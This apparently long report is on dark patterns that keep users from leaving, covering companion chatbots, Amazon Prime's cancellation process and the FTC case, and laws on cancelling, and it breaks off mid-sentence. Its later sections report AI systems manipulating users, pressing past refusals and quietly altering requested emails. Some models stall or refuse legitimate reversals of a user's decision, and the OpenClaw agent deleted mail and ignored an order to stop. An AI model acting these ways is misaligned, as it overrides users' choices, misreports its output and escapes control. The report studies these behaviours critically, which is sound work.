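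Chen and Hiniker's interviews can't show how common such experiences are, because the two recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord and approached people who had already written publicly about their AI relationships. Ten of the sixteen participants were still in the relationship, and several described real comfort. One felt less lonely while traveling because her companion talked as if it knew the town. Chen and Hiniker also count as coaxing some mild remarks that a human partner might make. For example, one companion told a student to enjoy his day and report back in the evening, which left him free to go.

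Leaving silently doesn't always avoid these tactics. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) went step by step through five of the most popular companion apps, before and after paying for a subscription, and found substantial dark patterns in all of them. Whenever they closed a chat in HiWaifu, one of the five, a pop-up suggested similar characters to talk to. This kind of pop-up doesn't depend on detecting a farewell phrase, so it can reach the majority of users, who never say goodbye.

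### Catalogs and benchmarks

Researchers have also tried to list such tactics and measure them across many models. Joshi and colleagues describe 37 dark patterns that could occur in chatbots, from hidden data collection to guilt-tripping. They adapted the list from earlier research on websites, games and other technology, so designers can use it to know what to look for, but it doesn't measure how often each pattern occurs.

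Several of Joshi and colleagues' examples come from general-purpose assistants. ChatGPT has ended answers with teasers such as "If you want, I'll tell you what it is", which resemble Jessie's "one more thing". OpenAI has sensibly added a message that suggests taking a break after a long session, but Joshi and colleagues object to its design. "Keep chatting" is a large black button, while the option to leave is small plain text reading "This was helpful". They recommend natural stopping points, easy exits, and simulated emotions only for users who have asked for them.

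*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts to test models for six dark patterns, one of which is user retention. Across 14 models, it found dark patterns in about half of the conversations. The prompts were written to bring out these patterns, which are probably less common in everyday use.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) describes a similar test, based on Reddit posts by people who had grown close to ChatGPT. The test has 368 prompts, including one in which a user says the chatbot is the only one who truly understands them. All four models tested encouraged companionship much more often than they set boundaries. In reply to that prompt, Google's Gemma-3 said the message brightened its day and asked what else was on the user's mind. Anthropic's Claude also thanked the user, but encouraged them to look after their human relationships.

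INTIMA's prompts cover 31 kinds of user behavior, such as expressing love, grief or loneliness, but not saying goodbye. Its retention score instead counts follow-up questions that go beyond what the user needs. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) reports that curiosity was the most common emotion in Replika's replies to simulated users, at 39.8%, and suggests that this curiosity keeps people talking. Good listeners ask questions too, but a question becomes a problem when the other person has already said they have to go.

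Testing one reply at a time can also miss harm that develops later. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten models play companions in 1,300 settings, while another model played a user trying to draw out a particular harmful behavior. Their thirteen categories of harm include manipulation and control. On average, the companion did something harmful in 9.8% of one-exchange conversations and 28.1% of seven-exchange ones. In most of the harmful seven-exchange conversations, the first reply was safe.

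A longer conversation has more replies that can go wrong, so this result doesn't mean that companions become more dangerous as a conversation goes on. If every reply had carried an independent 9.8% risk, about half of the seven-exchange conversations would have contained a harmful one, well above the 28.1% that Liao and colleagues found. Averaged over all lengths, the rate was 3.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 43.2% for Qwen3-32B, so a company can reduce the risk considerably by choosing a different model for its companions.

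Liao and colleagues also used the failures to train a filter that checks a companion's latest reply. It recognized these harms much better than a general-purpose filter, but its F1 score was 68%, so it still made many mistakes. Manipulative replies to a goodbye should be easier to catch than most of these harms, because the developer knows when to look. A simulated user could say "I'm going to head off now" at different points in a conversation, and the developer could count how often the companion does anything other than say goodbye.

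## Cancelling Amazon Prime, and the law on leaving a service

Someone who says goodbye to a companion app can close it whatever the chatbot replies, but a subscriber who gives up halfway through cancelling keeps paying. In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Amazon over Prime, a membership that includes faster delivery and streaming video and cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year. The FTC alleged that Amazon had signed people up without their informed consent and made it hard to leave. Amazon settled in 2025 without admitting the allegations, so no jury decided whether they were true.

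### Six clicks to leave

The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) describes Prime's cancellation process page by page. Amazon called the process Iliad, the name of Homer's long poem about the Trojan War, and used it in the United States from 2016 until about April 2023. Cancelling on a computer took at least six clicks, compared with one or two to join.

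| Page | What the member saw | What they had to click |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's home page | A menu with "Prime Membership" eleventh in its third column | "Prime Membership" |
| Membership page | A smaller menu that also offered to share benefits or send a reminder before renewal | "Manage Membership", then "End Membership" |
| First cancellation page | The Prime services they had used, with links to go and use them again | "Continue to Cancel" |
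| Second cancellation page | Annual billing at a lower price, discounts for students and people on government assistance, and a warning about lost offers | "Continue to Cancel" |
| Third cancellation page | Five choices: get a reminder, keep the membership, pause it, end it on a later date, or end it now | "End Now" |

Clicking "End Membership" only took the member to the three cancellation pages, where most of the other links led out of the process without cancelling. By the last page, Amazon had offered a reminder four times and the chance to stay three times. On a phone, cancelling took at least eight clicks over eight pages. A group of Amazon employees reported in 2020 that customers had trouble finding the start of the process, and that some left partway through believing they had cancelled.

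The FTC stressed that only one of the five final choices cancelled the membership immediately. That is accurate but slightly unfair to Amazon, because members could also stop future charges by choosing to end their membership on a later date. They could then use Prime until the end of the period they had paid for, but received no refund.

### Designs that work against a refusal

Iliad is an example of obstruction, a dark pattern that adds unnecessary steps to discourage people from doing something. Obstruction also makes a company's records harder to interpret, because a member who doesn't finish cancelling may have changed their mind, run out of patience or misread a button.

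Even one extra click can change what people choose. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had people install a browser extension that varied the cookie requests they saw on real websites. Hiding the choices behind an additional click increased consent more than any other design they tested, while purely visual tricks had smaller effects.

Another dark pattern is to keep asking after someone has refused. An app may ask to send notifications and offer only "Yes" and "Not Now", then ask again two weeks later. Users can't refuse permanently, so the app's records show them as undecided even when many have made up their minds.

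Confirmshaming uses emotive wording to make people feel guilty or foolish for declining. On Amazon's sign-up pages, for example, people who didn't want Prime had to click "No thanks, I do not want fast, free delivery". They were refusing a subscription, and most of them presumably did want free delivery, so the link misstated their choice.

### What Amazon learned from people who left

When Amazon asked people why they were cancelling Prime, some said they had never meant to join. Its researchers took these answers as evidence of a fault in the sign-up pages, where the button that started a Prime trial might say only "Get FREE Two-Day Delivery". One employee reminded a vice-president that an unexpected $12.99 charge "could mean grocery money for a family".

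According to the FTC, Amazon repeatedly experimented with clearer sign-up pages from 2018 onward, but subscriptions fell and executives undid the changes. In September 2020, for example, it added a "No thanks" button and moved the price out of the fine print, then reversed these changes after they threatened Prime's financial goals. But if people had been joining by mistake, a clearer page was bound to reduce sign-ups. An internal memorandum from 2020 made much the same point, that clarity would reduce membership to the people who intended to be members.

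How Amazon judged its departments helps explain why it didn't accept that loss. It judged the Prime division by its number of subscribers, and the design researchers partly by how many customer frustrations they eliminated. When the two groups disagreed in 2019, a senior executive told the Prime division to improve the pages, but only "while not hurting signups".

Amazon measured Iliad's success by the number of cancellations it prevented. Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* cites leaked documents in which cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced the process. This figure doesn't distinguish members who gave up on cancelling from those who found a cheaper plan and were glad to stay. It would be more useful to know whether the people who stayed went on using Prime. The FTC's complaint included the share who used no Prime services in the following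 thirty days, but the number is redacted in the public version.

In 2021 another memorandum included the question "How easy should we make it to cancel Prime?" One option was to let everyone cancel with a single click. The executives made no changes then. Under pressure from regulators, Amazon began shortening the process in the European Union later that year and in the United States about two years afterward.

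### Mild and aggressive pressure

Companies rarely publish tests of how well such designs work, but Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019) published one in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. They told a representative sample of Americans that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan. The plan was fictitious, but participants believed their own money was at stake. Everyone could decline, and the researchers randomly varied how hard declining was.

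The control group had a plain choice between accepting and declining. In the mild version, the first screen offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options", and people who wanted to decline then saw wording that implied they didn't care about protecting themselves. The aggressive version also made people wait through pages about identity theft and answer a confusingly worded final question. Strahilevitz (2022) gives the acceptance rates in two forms, because some people quit the experiment before finishing.

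| Pressure | Accepted the plan | Accepted, if quitting counts as declining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

The difference between the two columns implies that roughly one in eight people in the aggressive group left. Luguri and Strahilevitz found a strong backlash against the aggressive version but not the mild one.

This is why mild pressure can be the greater worry. Out of 1,000 customers, the mild version would get about 140 more sign-ups than a plain choice and annoy hardly anyone. The aggressive version would get about 260 more, but around 120 people would leave and many others would be in a bad mood. A company that wants customers to come back has good reason to keep using mild pressure. Since those customers don't get angry, few will complain to the company or a regulator. The "one more thing" teasers in companion apps had the same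 advantage.

The mild version also worked better on people with less education. Later research hasn't settled who is most vulnerable, so a rule protecting only certain groups might miss many of the people it was meant for.

Luguri and Strahilevitz propose that a dark pattern should be illegal if it more than doubles the acceptance rate of a neutral design, because any given customer who accepts then more likely than not does so because of the design. In their experiment, 11 of every 26 people who accepted under mild pressure would probably have accepted anyway, while the other 15, or 58%, accepted because of the pressure.

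The test is easy to run, since online companies already compare designs on large groups of customers, but the company has to choose the neutral design carefully. Half price is a good deal, so offering it might double the number of subscribers who stay, even without manipulation. To measure manipulation, a company would have to make the same offer in both versions and change only how easy it was to refuse.

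The experiment is also limited because it tested one unfamiliar plan that nobody had asked for. Its results apply more to people who joined Prime by accident than to longtime members thinking of leaving.

### One question or an obstacle course

Swift (2025), in *High-stakes Amazon trial against US FTC could set precedent for subscriptions*, reported that Amazon was expected to argue at trial that it offered "multiple simple methods" of cancelling. Members could phone customer service or use an online chat, for example, although the FTC alleged that Amazon required its agents to encourage callers to use Iliad. Amazon also objected that the FTC was trying to punish it for "manipulative" design, a concept nobody had defined.

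Companies also have a reasonable case for saying something before a customer cancels, since some people object only to the price or timing and not to the service itself. A member leaving because of the price may not know that people on government assistance pay less, and someone going abroad for three months might prefer to pause. Ending Prime also stopped other subscriptions tied to it from renewing, which a member would want to know beforehand. A confirmation screen can also catch a mistaken click.

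A question is fair if the person can answer "no" and that answer settles the matter. Amazon could have met this standard with a single page that listed what the member would lose, offered a discount or a pause, and put a working "End Now" button beside the offer. The member would then have had to refuse only once. Instead, refusing on the first page of Iliad led to a second page that asked again.

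California has written something close to this into its law on automatic renewals. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2025, a company may show a discount to someone cancelling online, but it must display a "click to cancel" button at the same time.

A company that wants to know why people leave can ask after it has cancelled their membership. Fewer people may answer, but those who do have no reason to pick whichever answer gets them out fastest.

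### How the case ended

The main law in the case was the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires companies to provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges but doesn't define "simple". *Order Denying Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2024), from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, drew on earlier cases. In one, a court had required that cancelling be at least as simple as signing up. In another, MyLife.com customers could cancel only by phone, after sitting through a six-part sales script, and a judge had found that no reasonable person could call that simple. The Washington court allowed the FTC's claim about Iliad to go ahead.

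In September 2025 the same court ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking people's billing details before telling them all of Prime's terms, but it left the dispute over the cancellation process to a jury. MediaPost's *Amazon Violated Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, Judge Rules* explains that the FTC had evidence that "End Membership" misled people, while Amazon had evidence that customers could readily find, understand and complete the process. The trial began on September 22, and the two sides settled within days.

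Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion for refunds. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2025) sets out the other terms, which bind Amazon for ten years. Cancelling Prime must not be "difficult, costly, confusing, or time consuming", and members must be able to cancel through the same medium they used to join. The sign-up pages must have a clear button for declining, without wording such as "no thanks, I don't want free shipping".

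People could qualify for a refund if they had started to cancel online and not finished, or had accepted an offer to stay by mistake. They also had to have used no more than ten Prime benefits in a twelve-month period. The order used people's later behavior to help distinguish those who had wanted to leave from those who had decided to stay, which Amazon's count of prevented cancellations didn't do.

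The FTC estimated that unwanted enrollment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people, and said the refunds gave them "full relief". But each refund is capped at $51, less than four months of fees, so someone who had paid for a year or more without wanting Prime would get back only part of the money.

The order also doesn't ban "save offers" or limit their number. It defines a save offer as any attempt to retain someone who is trying to cancel. Four pages of offers might well be too "time consuming", but two might not be, and the FTC would have to argue the point again.

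### Laws that protect leaving

The settlement covers only Prime. The FTC had tried to set a general standard in October 2024 with its "click to cancel" rule, which would have required sellers to provide disclosures and make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. An earlier draft also barred companies from making save offers unless the customer agreed to hear them, but the FTC dropped that part.

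A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a required analysis of the rule's costs. The court didn't decide that such a rule would be unlawful, and in December 2025 the FTC asked for public comments on a petition to write it again. Until a new rule takes effect, the FTC has to rely on the older law and argue case by case about what "simple" means. Alston & Bird (2025), a law firm, took the Amazon settlement as a sign that the agency would keep scrutinizing subscriptions.

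In the European Union, Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to choose freely. It allows the European Commission to issue guidance on specific practices, including asking again after a user has already chosen and making a service harder to leave than to join. But the ban has large gaps. It doesn't apply to practices that EU laws on unfair commercial practices and data protection already cover. It also applies only to platforms that publish their users' content, so a chatbot that talks privately with one person may fall outside it.

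Since June 2026, a separate EU law has required online sellers to provide a button for withdrawing from a contract. It directly protects the buyer's ability to leave, but only during the withdrawal period, which is usually fourteen days.

The European Commission plans a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns, addictive design and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a formal proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act can't yet help anyone trying to leave a service.

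American laws on companion chatbots mostly require disclosure. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. When a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. Companies must also have a plan for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. An early version of the bill would have restricted rewards designed to increase chatbot use, but legislators removed that part. New York's law also requires regular reminders that the companion isn't human. Neither law regulates how a chatbot may reply when a user says goodbye.

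HB 2225, a bill that Washington State's legislature considered in 2026, includes protections for minors against chatbots that simulate loneliness, guilt or distress when a user wants to end a conversation or delete an account.

China's internet regulator proposed broader protection in its draft rules on human-like AI, published in December 2025. Under the draft, companies that offer emotional companionship would have to provide an easy way to exit and could not obstruct users who want to leave. When a user asked to exit, with a button or a keyword, the service would have to stop promptly. A companion chatbot that replied to "I think I'll log off now" by saying it had one more thing to tell the user would probably break that rule, even if it regularly reminded the user that it was a machine.

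## What AI agents do after a user says no

China's draft rules would require a companion app to stop when its user presses a button or types a keyword. Software can easily detect a keyword, but most resistance takes other forms. People argue, explain why a suggestion won't suit them, ask for something else or stop answering. An agent has to recognize all of these as resistance before it can respond, and the software then needs a way to keep that response in effect beyond the next message.

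### How people push back in a chat

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) recorded how people resist a chatbot that tries to manipulate them. They had 488 American adults choose a topic they were unsure about, such as whether to trust companies with their data, and ask a chatbot for advice. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to steer each person toward a harmful view. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money toward risky decisions.

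After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the screen labeled manipulative replies and explained the tactic and the likely motive to anyone who clicked. The other 250 participants saw no warnings and moved an average of 15.3 points toward the chatbot's view on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for those who were warned.

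An ordinary app couldn't easily copy these warnings, because the labels came from the chatbot's own plans, where it chose a tactic before writing each reply. When the researchers asked another language model to identify the tactics from the text alone, its answers hardly matched those of human raters.

Smith and colleagues then sorted the 1,927 messages from the people who had seen warnings into sixteen types. The table lists ten of these types. A message could belong to more than one.

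| What the user did | Example | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Went along with the chatbot | "Ok thank you, that could be helpful" | 38.8% |
| Questioned its reasoning | "Do they sell my data?" | 12.7% |
| Objected from their own situation or values | "i think they are trying to get into my phone" | 12.0% |
| Asked for something more specific | "Can you name like specific stocks or etfs" | 11.8% |
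| Refused a suggestion | "I'm good with the paper" | 6.6% |
| Asked for another view | "what are the other ways?" | 5.5% |
| Expressed disbelief | "Interesting, I am not sure I believe you" | 5.4% |
| Accused it of having an agenda | "it feels like you are steering me" | 3.2% |
| Told it to drop a line of argument | "could you stop pushing the paid apps" | 1.0% |
| Told it to stop manipulating | "I need objective advice, not flattery" | 0.4% |

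A system that listened only for "no" and "stop" would respond to the refusals and the two kinds of command, which together made up about 8% of messages. Yet nearly half of all messages contained some resistance, even leaving out requests for specifics, which often look more like interest. Such a system would therefore miss about five in every six messages in which someone resisted. (The count of refusals is slightly low, because the researchers grouped a few curt ones, such as "just declining", with other short replies.)

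The messages of resistance that chatbots miss are often more useful than a plain refusal, because someone who objects by describing their own situation also explains why they don't want the suggestion. Someone who asks "what are the other ways?" has probably lost interest in the first way, but a chatbot that treats this as an ordinary question may give one more argument for it.

These percentages cover whole conversations, including messages people sent before the warning appeared. But most of the messages came after it, and the warning may have prompted some of the resistance, so ordinary users may push back less. Participants also had to send at least seven messages, which means nobody could resist by leaving.

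Smith and colleagues want a system to change its behavior when a user resists. After a refusal, a request for balance or a sign of discomfort, the system might drop its hidden objective, present competing views or hand the conversation to an agent without the same incentive. They also propose that evaluators continue the test after a user pushes back, to check whether the model stops manipulating.

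Their own chatbot shows why that test would be hard to design. Its instructions were to back off whenever someone resisted, but also to keep pursuing its objective. An agent like this could reply neutrally to an objection and try a different tactic two messages later. It would pass a test that checked only the next reply, so evaluators would have to follow the conversation for longer. They would also have to include indirect objections, since an agent that obeys "stop" may ignore "I can't afford that".

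### A coach that its users ignored

People who are free to stop answering often do. In the trial of PITCH, the planning coach that messaged twelve graduate students twice a day, Abbas and colleagues found that on average 24.0% of the students' turns in a conversation were silences and only 2.5% were refusals. Students left PITCH's last message unanswered in 109 of the 336 conversations.

But not all of that silence was a rejection. PITCH replied to every message, including goodbyes. When one student typed "Bye", it wished her a fantastic day, and when she typed "Bye" again, it offered to help her plan another day. She could end the conversation only by ignoring it. Abbas and colleagues worry that this could teach people to ignore the coach in general.

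The refusals were rarer but more informative. Eleven of the twelve students refused something at least once, and 39% of refusals came with an explanation. For example, one student turned down a snack on a hike because she was fasting.

PITCH did not always use such explanations. One morning, its assigned goal was to get a student to set aside time for focused work. The student had a migraine. PITCH said it was sorry and suggested a distraction-free block of time for when they felt better. The student said they would start work as soon as they could, and PITCH asked for one to two hours "immediately after you feel better to maximize productivity". The student said it might be possible if there was time before class. When PITCH tried to set a time after class, the student wrote, "No thanks."

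A log of explicit refusals would contain only that last message, but the student had mentioned the migraine three messages earlier. PITCH kept pressing for a session that day and changed only the time.

Students refused more often when PITCH pursued a different specific goal each day (3.7% of turns) than when it had a fixed, general goal (1.2%). But they also took up more of its suggestions (10.5% against 6.6%). Specific suggestions give people more to accept or refuse, so a developer who only minimized refusals might produce a coach that never suggests anything definite.

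Abbas and colleagues propose a separate module that would detect resistance and switch the coach to a more suitable goal, or have it ask about the person's situation before giving advice. The module would also need to judge how long an objection lasts. A migraine is a good reason to drop the subject for a day, but the student may still want help concentrating next week.

### Four ways to store "maybe later"

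How long a refusal stays in effect often depends on code that users never see. Feng and colleagues inspected twelve open-source projects and traced how several agents handle a refusal. Suppose each of the four agents below makes an offer, and the user answers "maybe later".

| Agent | What the software does with a refusal | What could go wrong with "maybe later" |
|---|---|---|
| N.E.K.O, a companion that invites users to play mini-games | Waits longer before the next invitation | The user was politely saying "never", and the invitations resume |
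| Leon, an assistant | Has a model judge whether the reply was a refusal, and if so makes similar suggestions less often | The model treats a postponement as a refusal, or a polite refusal as a postponement |
| GAIA, an assistant | Relies on an instruction telling the model not to repeat offers the user has declined | The model doesn't count the reply as declining, or doesn't follow the instruction |
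| Miru, a companion | Writes the user's response into its record of the relationship | A passing remark affects how the companion treats the user for months |

Feng and colleagues distinguish refusals that bind the agent from those that are only advisory. A binding refusal triggers a rule that the program enforces regardless of the model's output. N.E.K.O enforces a longer wait this way, and Leon enforces a reduction in similar suggestions once the model has judged that the user refused. In GAIA a refusal is advisory, because nothing in the code stops the model from making the same offer again.

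A binding rule doesn't guarantee that users get what they asked for. N.E.K.O's wait suits someone who meant "later", but for someone who never wants to play, it only spaces out the interruptions. Leon's rule could be worse than an advisory one if the model misreads the reply, because the program will enforce the mistake reliably. A user who wanted a suggestion that evening might not get one for a long time and wouldn't know why.

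It therefore also matters whether the user can find out what the agent has stored. Anyone who knows where to look can read a waiting time in a settings file. Miru's record is much harder to check, since it holds a model's interpretation of the user, and Feng and colleagues found no code that displays it. If a user says "maybe later" because they are making dinner, the model might record that they are growing distant, and the user can't correct a note they don't know about.

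Feng and colleagues recommend that developers store refusals as configured rules rather than as instructions to the model, and let users inspect and revise them. If a reply is ambiguous, the agent also needs to find out which rule to store. It could ask, "Later today, or should I stop suggesting this?" If the user chooses to stop, the program could block the suggestion and list it in the settings, where the user can allow it again.

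The researchers read the code without running it, so they can't say how often GAIA's model follows its instruction or how often Leon's misjudges a reply. The code of most commercial assistants isn't public, so it is even harder to learn how they handle a refusal.

### Messages that nobody asked for

The same projects differ in how they treat silence when deciding whether to contact a user. Miru may send a brief hello if a user has been quiet for a long time or hasn't replied to its last message. Its instructions describe a long absence as a possible sign of coldness. Someone who ignored Miru because they wanted fewer messages could get more. N.E.K.O's code pauses contact after the user says goodbye, unlike the companion apps that tried to delay people who were leaving.

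The assistant Sentient uses a model to decide whether a suggestion is worth an interruption, and its code then holds back any notification during quiet hours. GAIA, another assistant, is allowed to start work on its own for a reminder or a task it is tracking, but not just because the user once mentioned wanting to do something.

The add-on dylan-heartbeat wakes a companion's model after a period of silence and, by default, sends whatever the model writes to the user's phone unless the model includes a special marker for taking no action. If the model wrote "She seems busy, so I'll leave her alone" but left out the marker, the user would get that sentence as a notification. Feng and colleagues recommend the opposite default, in which the program sends nothing unless the model clearly decides to send a message.

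They also suggest that a companion's messages may be harder to refuse than an assistant's. A user can dismiss an unwanted reminder as unhelpful, but a "thinking of you" message isn't meant to be useful, so turning off such messages may feel like rejecting someone.

### Holding people to what they said before

Agents that remember refusals can also make the opposite mistake of holding people to a "no" they have since taken back. *When History Overrides Intent*, which included the user report about the assistant that counted "final attempts", also tested six language models for this mistake.

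Each model spent ten rounds advising a simulated executive who had removed a senior technical employee called Alex. In one version, the executive insisted throughout that the decision was right. In another, the executive had doubts but kept concluding that it was right. In both, the executive then asked for an email offering Alex the job back. In a third version, the executive came to regret the decision but then asked for an announcement ruling out Alex's return. The executive never explained the change of mind.

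The models wrote the requested message in 197 of 270 runs. When five of the six models got the same requests without any earlier conversation, they wrote all 130 messages. When the models didn't write the message, it was evidently because of what the executive had said earlier rather than the request itself.

GPT-5.5 wrote the message in all 45 of its runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only 4, and in most of the others it asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. Kimi K2.6 wrote it in 8 of 15 runs after the executive had been firm and in 4 of 15 after the executive had wavered. The Kimi numbers are small, but they suggest that an assistant can become less willing to accept a person's eventual decision if the person thinks aloud before making it.

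The executive had asked only for a draft and could have read the model's concerns alongside it, although a good human adviser might also ask what had changed before helping to reverse an important decision. A model can do the task and still have an opinion. When the executive asked GPT-5.5 for its view after getting the draft, it gave one based on their earlier conversation every time.

Some models gave the executive a message but changed what it said. Of the 197 messages, 71 contained changes that nobody had requested, mostly apologies and conciliatory phrases. In a second scenario, a founder who had planned to take a company public decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Of 90 responses, only 9 included an email that stated this decision, while 45 included no email and 36 included one that described the plan as merely paused or delayed.

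A user can argue with an open objection but may send a quietly altered email without noticing the change. To see what people would do with an altered message, the study had 360 people play investors who had written a letter urging others to back a startup. When another investor pulled out, all 360 decided to withdraw their own money and asked an assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant's replies were scripted, and it gave 60 people a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference.

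Of those 60, 45 sent the letter, though they could have asked for changes first. Afterward, 34 of the 45 said they wanted to suspend the investment, but 11 said they still wanted to cancel it. The whole group rated the assistant as no more likely to question their decision than people who got the right letter did, so a survey about pushy assistants would have missed the problem.

The altered letter probably didn't change all 34 minds. Among people who received the correct letter, 43% also said at the end that they preferred to suspend. The money was imaginary, so many participants may not have cared much either way.

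The assistant first asked another group whether they wanted its view or wanted it to go straight ahead. Every letter this group sent was a real cancellation, but only 60.7% of them sent one, compared with 88.3% of those who got the right letter at once. The study treats this lower rate as a drawback of asking and advises assistants to ask only when the stakes justify it. But some of the people who sent nothing may have been glad of the chance to reconsider, in which case asking helped them.

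An assistant should use what it remembers to interpret an unclear request or raise a concern, but a clear new request should normally override an old refusal. The exception is a rule the user asked the assistant to keep, such as the one set by the programmer who wanted to learn without being given complete code.

### An agent that kept going

Sometimes an agent continues even after a user clearly tells it to stop. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a case from February 23, 2026, involving Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the software seems to have dropped the instruction to wait when it compressed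 the mail to fit the model's working memory. The agent started deleting messages and kept going after she told it to stop. She ran to the computer it was running on because, she wrote, "I couldn't stop it from my phone."

The lost instruction may explain why the agent began deleting, but not why it continued after it received a new message to stop. When Yue later asked whether it remembered her rule, the agent said that it did and that it had violated the rule. This answer is weak evidence about the cause, because her question had just reminded the agent of the rule.

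SmarterArticles also cites an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs. That figure covers overstepping in general, so it doesn't show how often agents ignore an order to stop.

In the off-switch game, a robot that leaves its switch alone is certain to stop when someone presses the switch, but typing "stop" into a chat works only if the agent receives, reads and obeys the message. A more reliable stop button would cut off the agent's access to the mailbox, whatever the model was doing, and would work from a phone.

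Developers can also limit what an agent is able to do. Feng and colleagues recommend read-only modes and a separate confirmation for each action. They interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions, and these people tended to enforce limits after something had gone wrong. One woman made her companion's access read-only after it had altered files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection. Yue had asked only for suggestions, and an agent can suggest which emails to delete without having permission to delete them.

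## What assistants are told to do when users object, refuse help or are in danger

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules that apply when a user says an assistant has its facts wrong, asks for help with an unwise plan, or mentions suicide and then turns down a helpline number. A stop button can keep an agent from deleting more emails, but it can't determine how an assistant should respond in these cases. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, and Anthropic's are in what it calls a constitution for its model, Claude.

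### Choices, engagement and honesty

OpenAI last revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists human agency as one of the five values behind the new text, meaning strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The rules on engagement and manipulation appear in the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025).

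The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution describes the character the company wants Claude to have and leaves more to Claude's judgment than OpenAI's Model Spec does. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026) thinks OpenAI's revision has, if anything, widened this difference, though he found the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

| Situation | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
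|---|---|---|
| The user makes a choice the model thinks unwise | Point out what the user may have overlooked, then leave the decision to them | Voice concerns, then respect the user's wishes |
| The user is growing attached to the model | Don't undermine their human relationships or escalate emotional closeness | Be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and don't encourage reliance the user wouldn't endorse on reflection |
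| The model could influence the user | Never steer them toward an agenda of the model's own, even by leaving facts out | Use only legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument |
| The user wants a different answer | Be willing to disagree, and don't guess at the view they want to hear | Be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic" |

The two documents nearly agree on unwise choices. The revised Spec warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting "its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". If a user wants to send an angry email, the model can mention the likely consequences and give the user a chance to reconsider, but it shouldn't treat its prediction that they will regret it as "a decision the user has already made". The models that told a founder's board that a cancelled stock-market listing was only paused did nearly the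 same thing.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The angry email may be one of these easy examples, since the user loses almost nothing by waiting ten minutes. The case is harder if the user has heard the warning twice and the email will end a marriage. The Spec's principle implies that the model should help even then.

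The rules on manipulation differ more, because OpenAI's is about whose goal the model serves and Anthropic's is about the methods it uses. One test in Anthropic's constitution is whether Claude would be comfortable telling the person how it was influencing them. An AI companion that says "one more thing" to keep someone from logging off would fail this test. A counselor using motivational interviewing could probably pass, because the method is public and the counselor could explain it to the client.

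OpenAI's ban on an agenda "of its own" does not rule out someone else's. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It says it generally gives developers this freedom, although some intentional deception breaks its usage policies. Anthropic also lets businesses customize Claude, but its constitution says they may not turn Claude against the users it is talking to. Deciding whether a discount offer during a cancellation does that would take judgment.

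Under the October 2025 Spec's rule on attachment, when a user says they feel lonely, the assistant should offer to talk and ask what would help. It should not say "talking to you makes me so happy". The rule is root-level, so neither developers nor users can switch it off.

Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that the Spec already prohibited sycophancy when OpenAI released its flattering update in April 2025. OpenAI has said that its models do not yet fully reflect the latest version of the Spec, Newsroom America reports. On the day that version came out, OpenAI also changed GPT-6 to flatter people less, but mainly for users on free or low-priced plans. The main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans stayed the same, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

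### When a user says the answer is wrong

Suppose a user asks an assistant to read a lease and draft a letter ending it. The assistant says the lease requires two months' notice. The user replies, "No, it's one."

If the user had said "I only want to give one month", that would have settled what to put in the letter. The assistant could have written it and told the user that the landlord may ask for another month's rent.

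The user has no such authority over the wording of the lease. "No, it's one" is evidence about the lease only if users say such things more often when the assistant is wrong than when it is right. Say the assistant is 95% sure of its reading, and that users object to 20% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is right after one objection is

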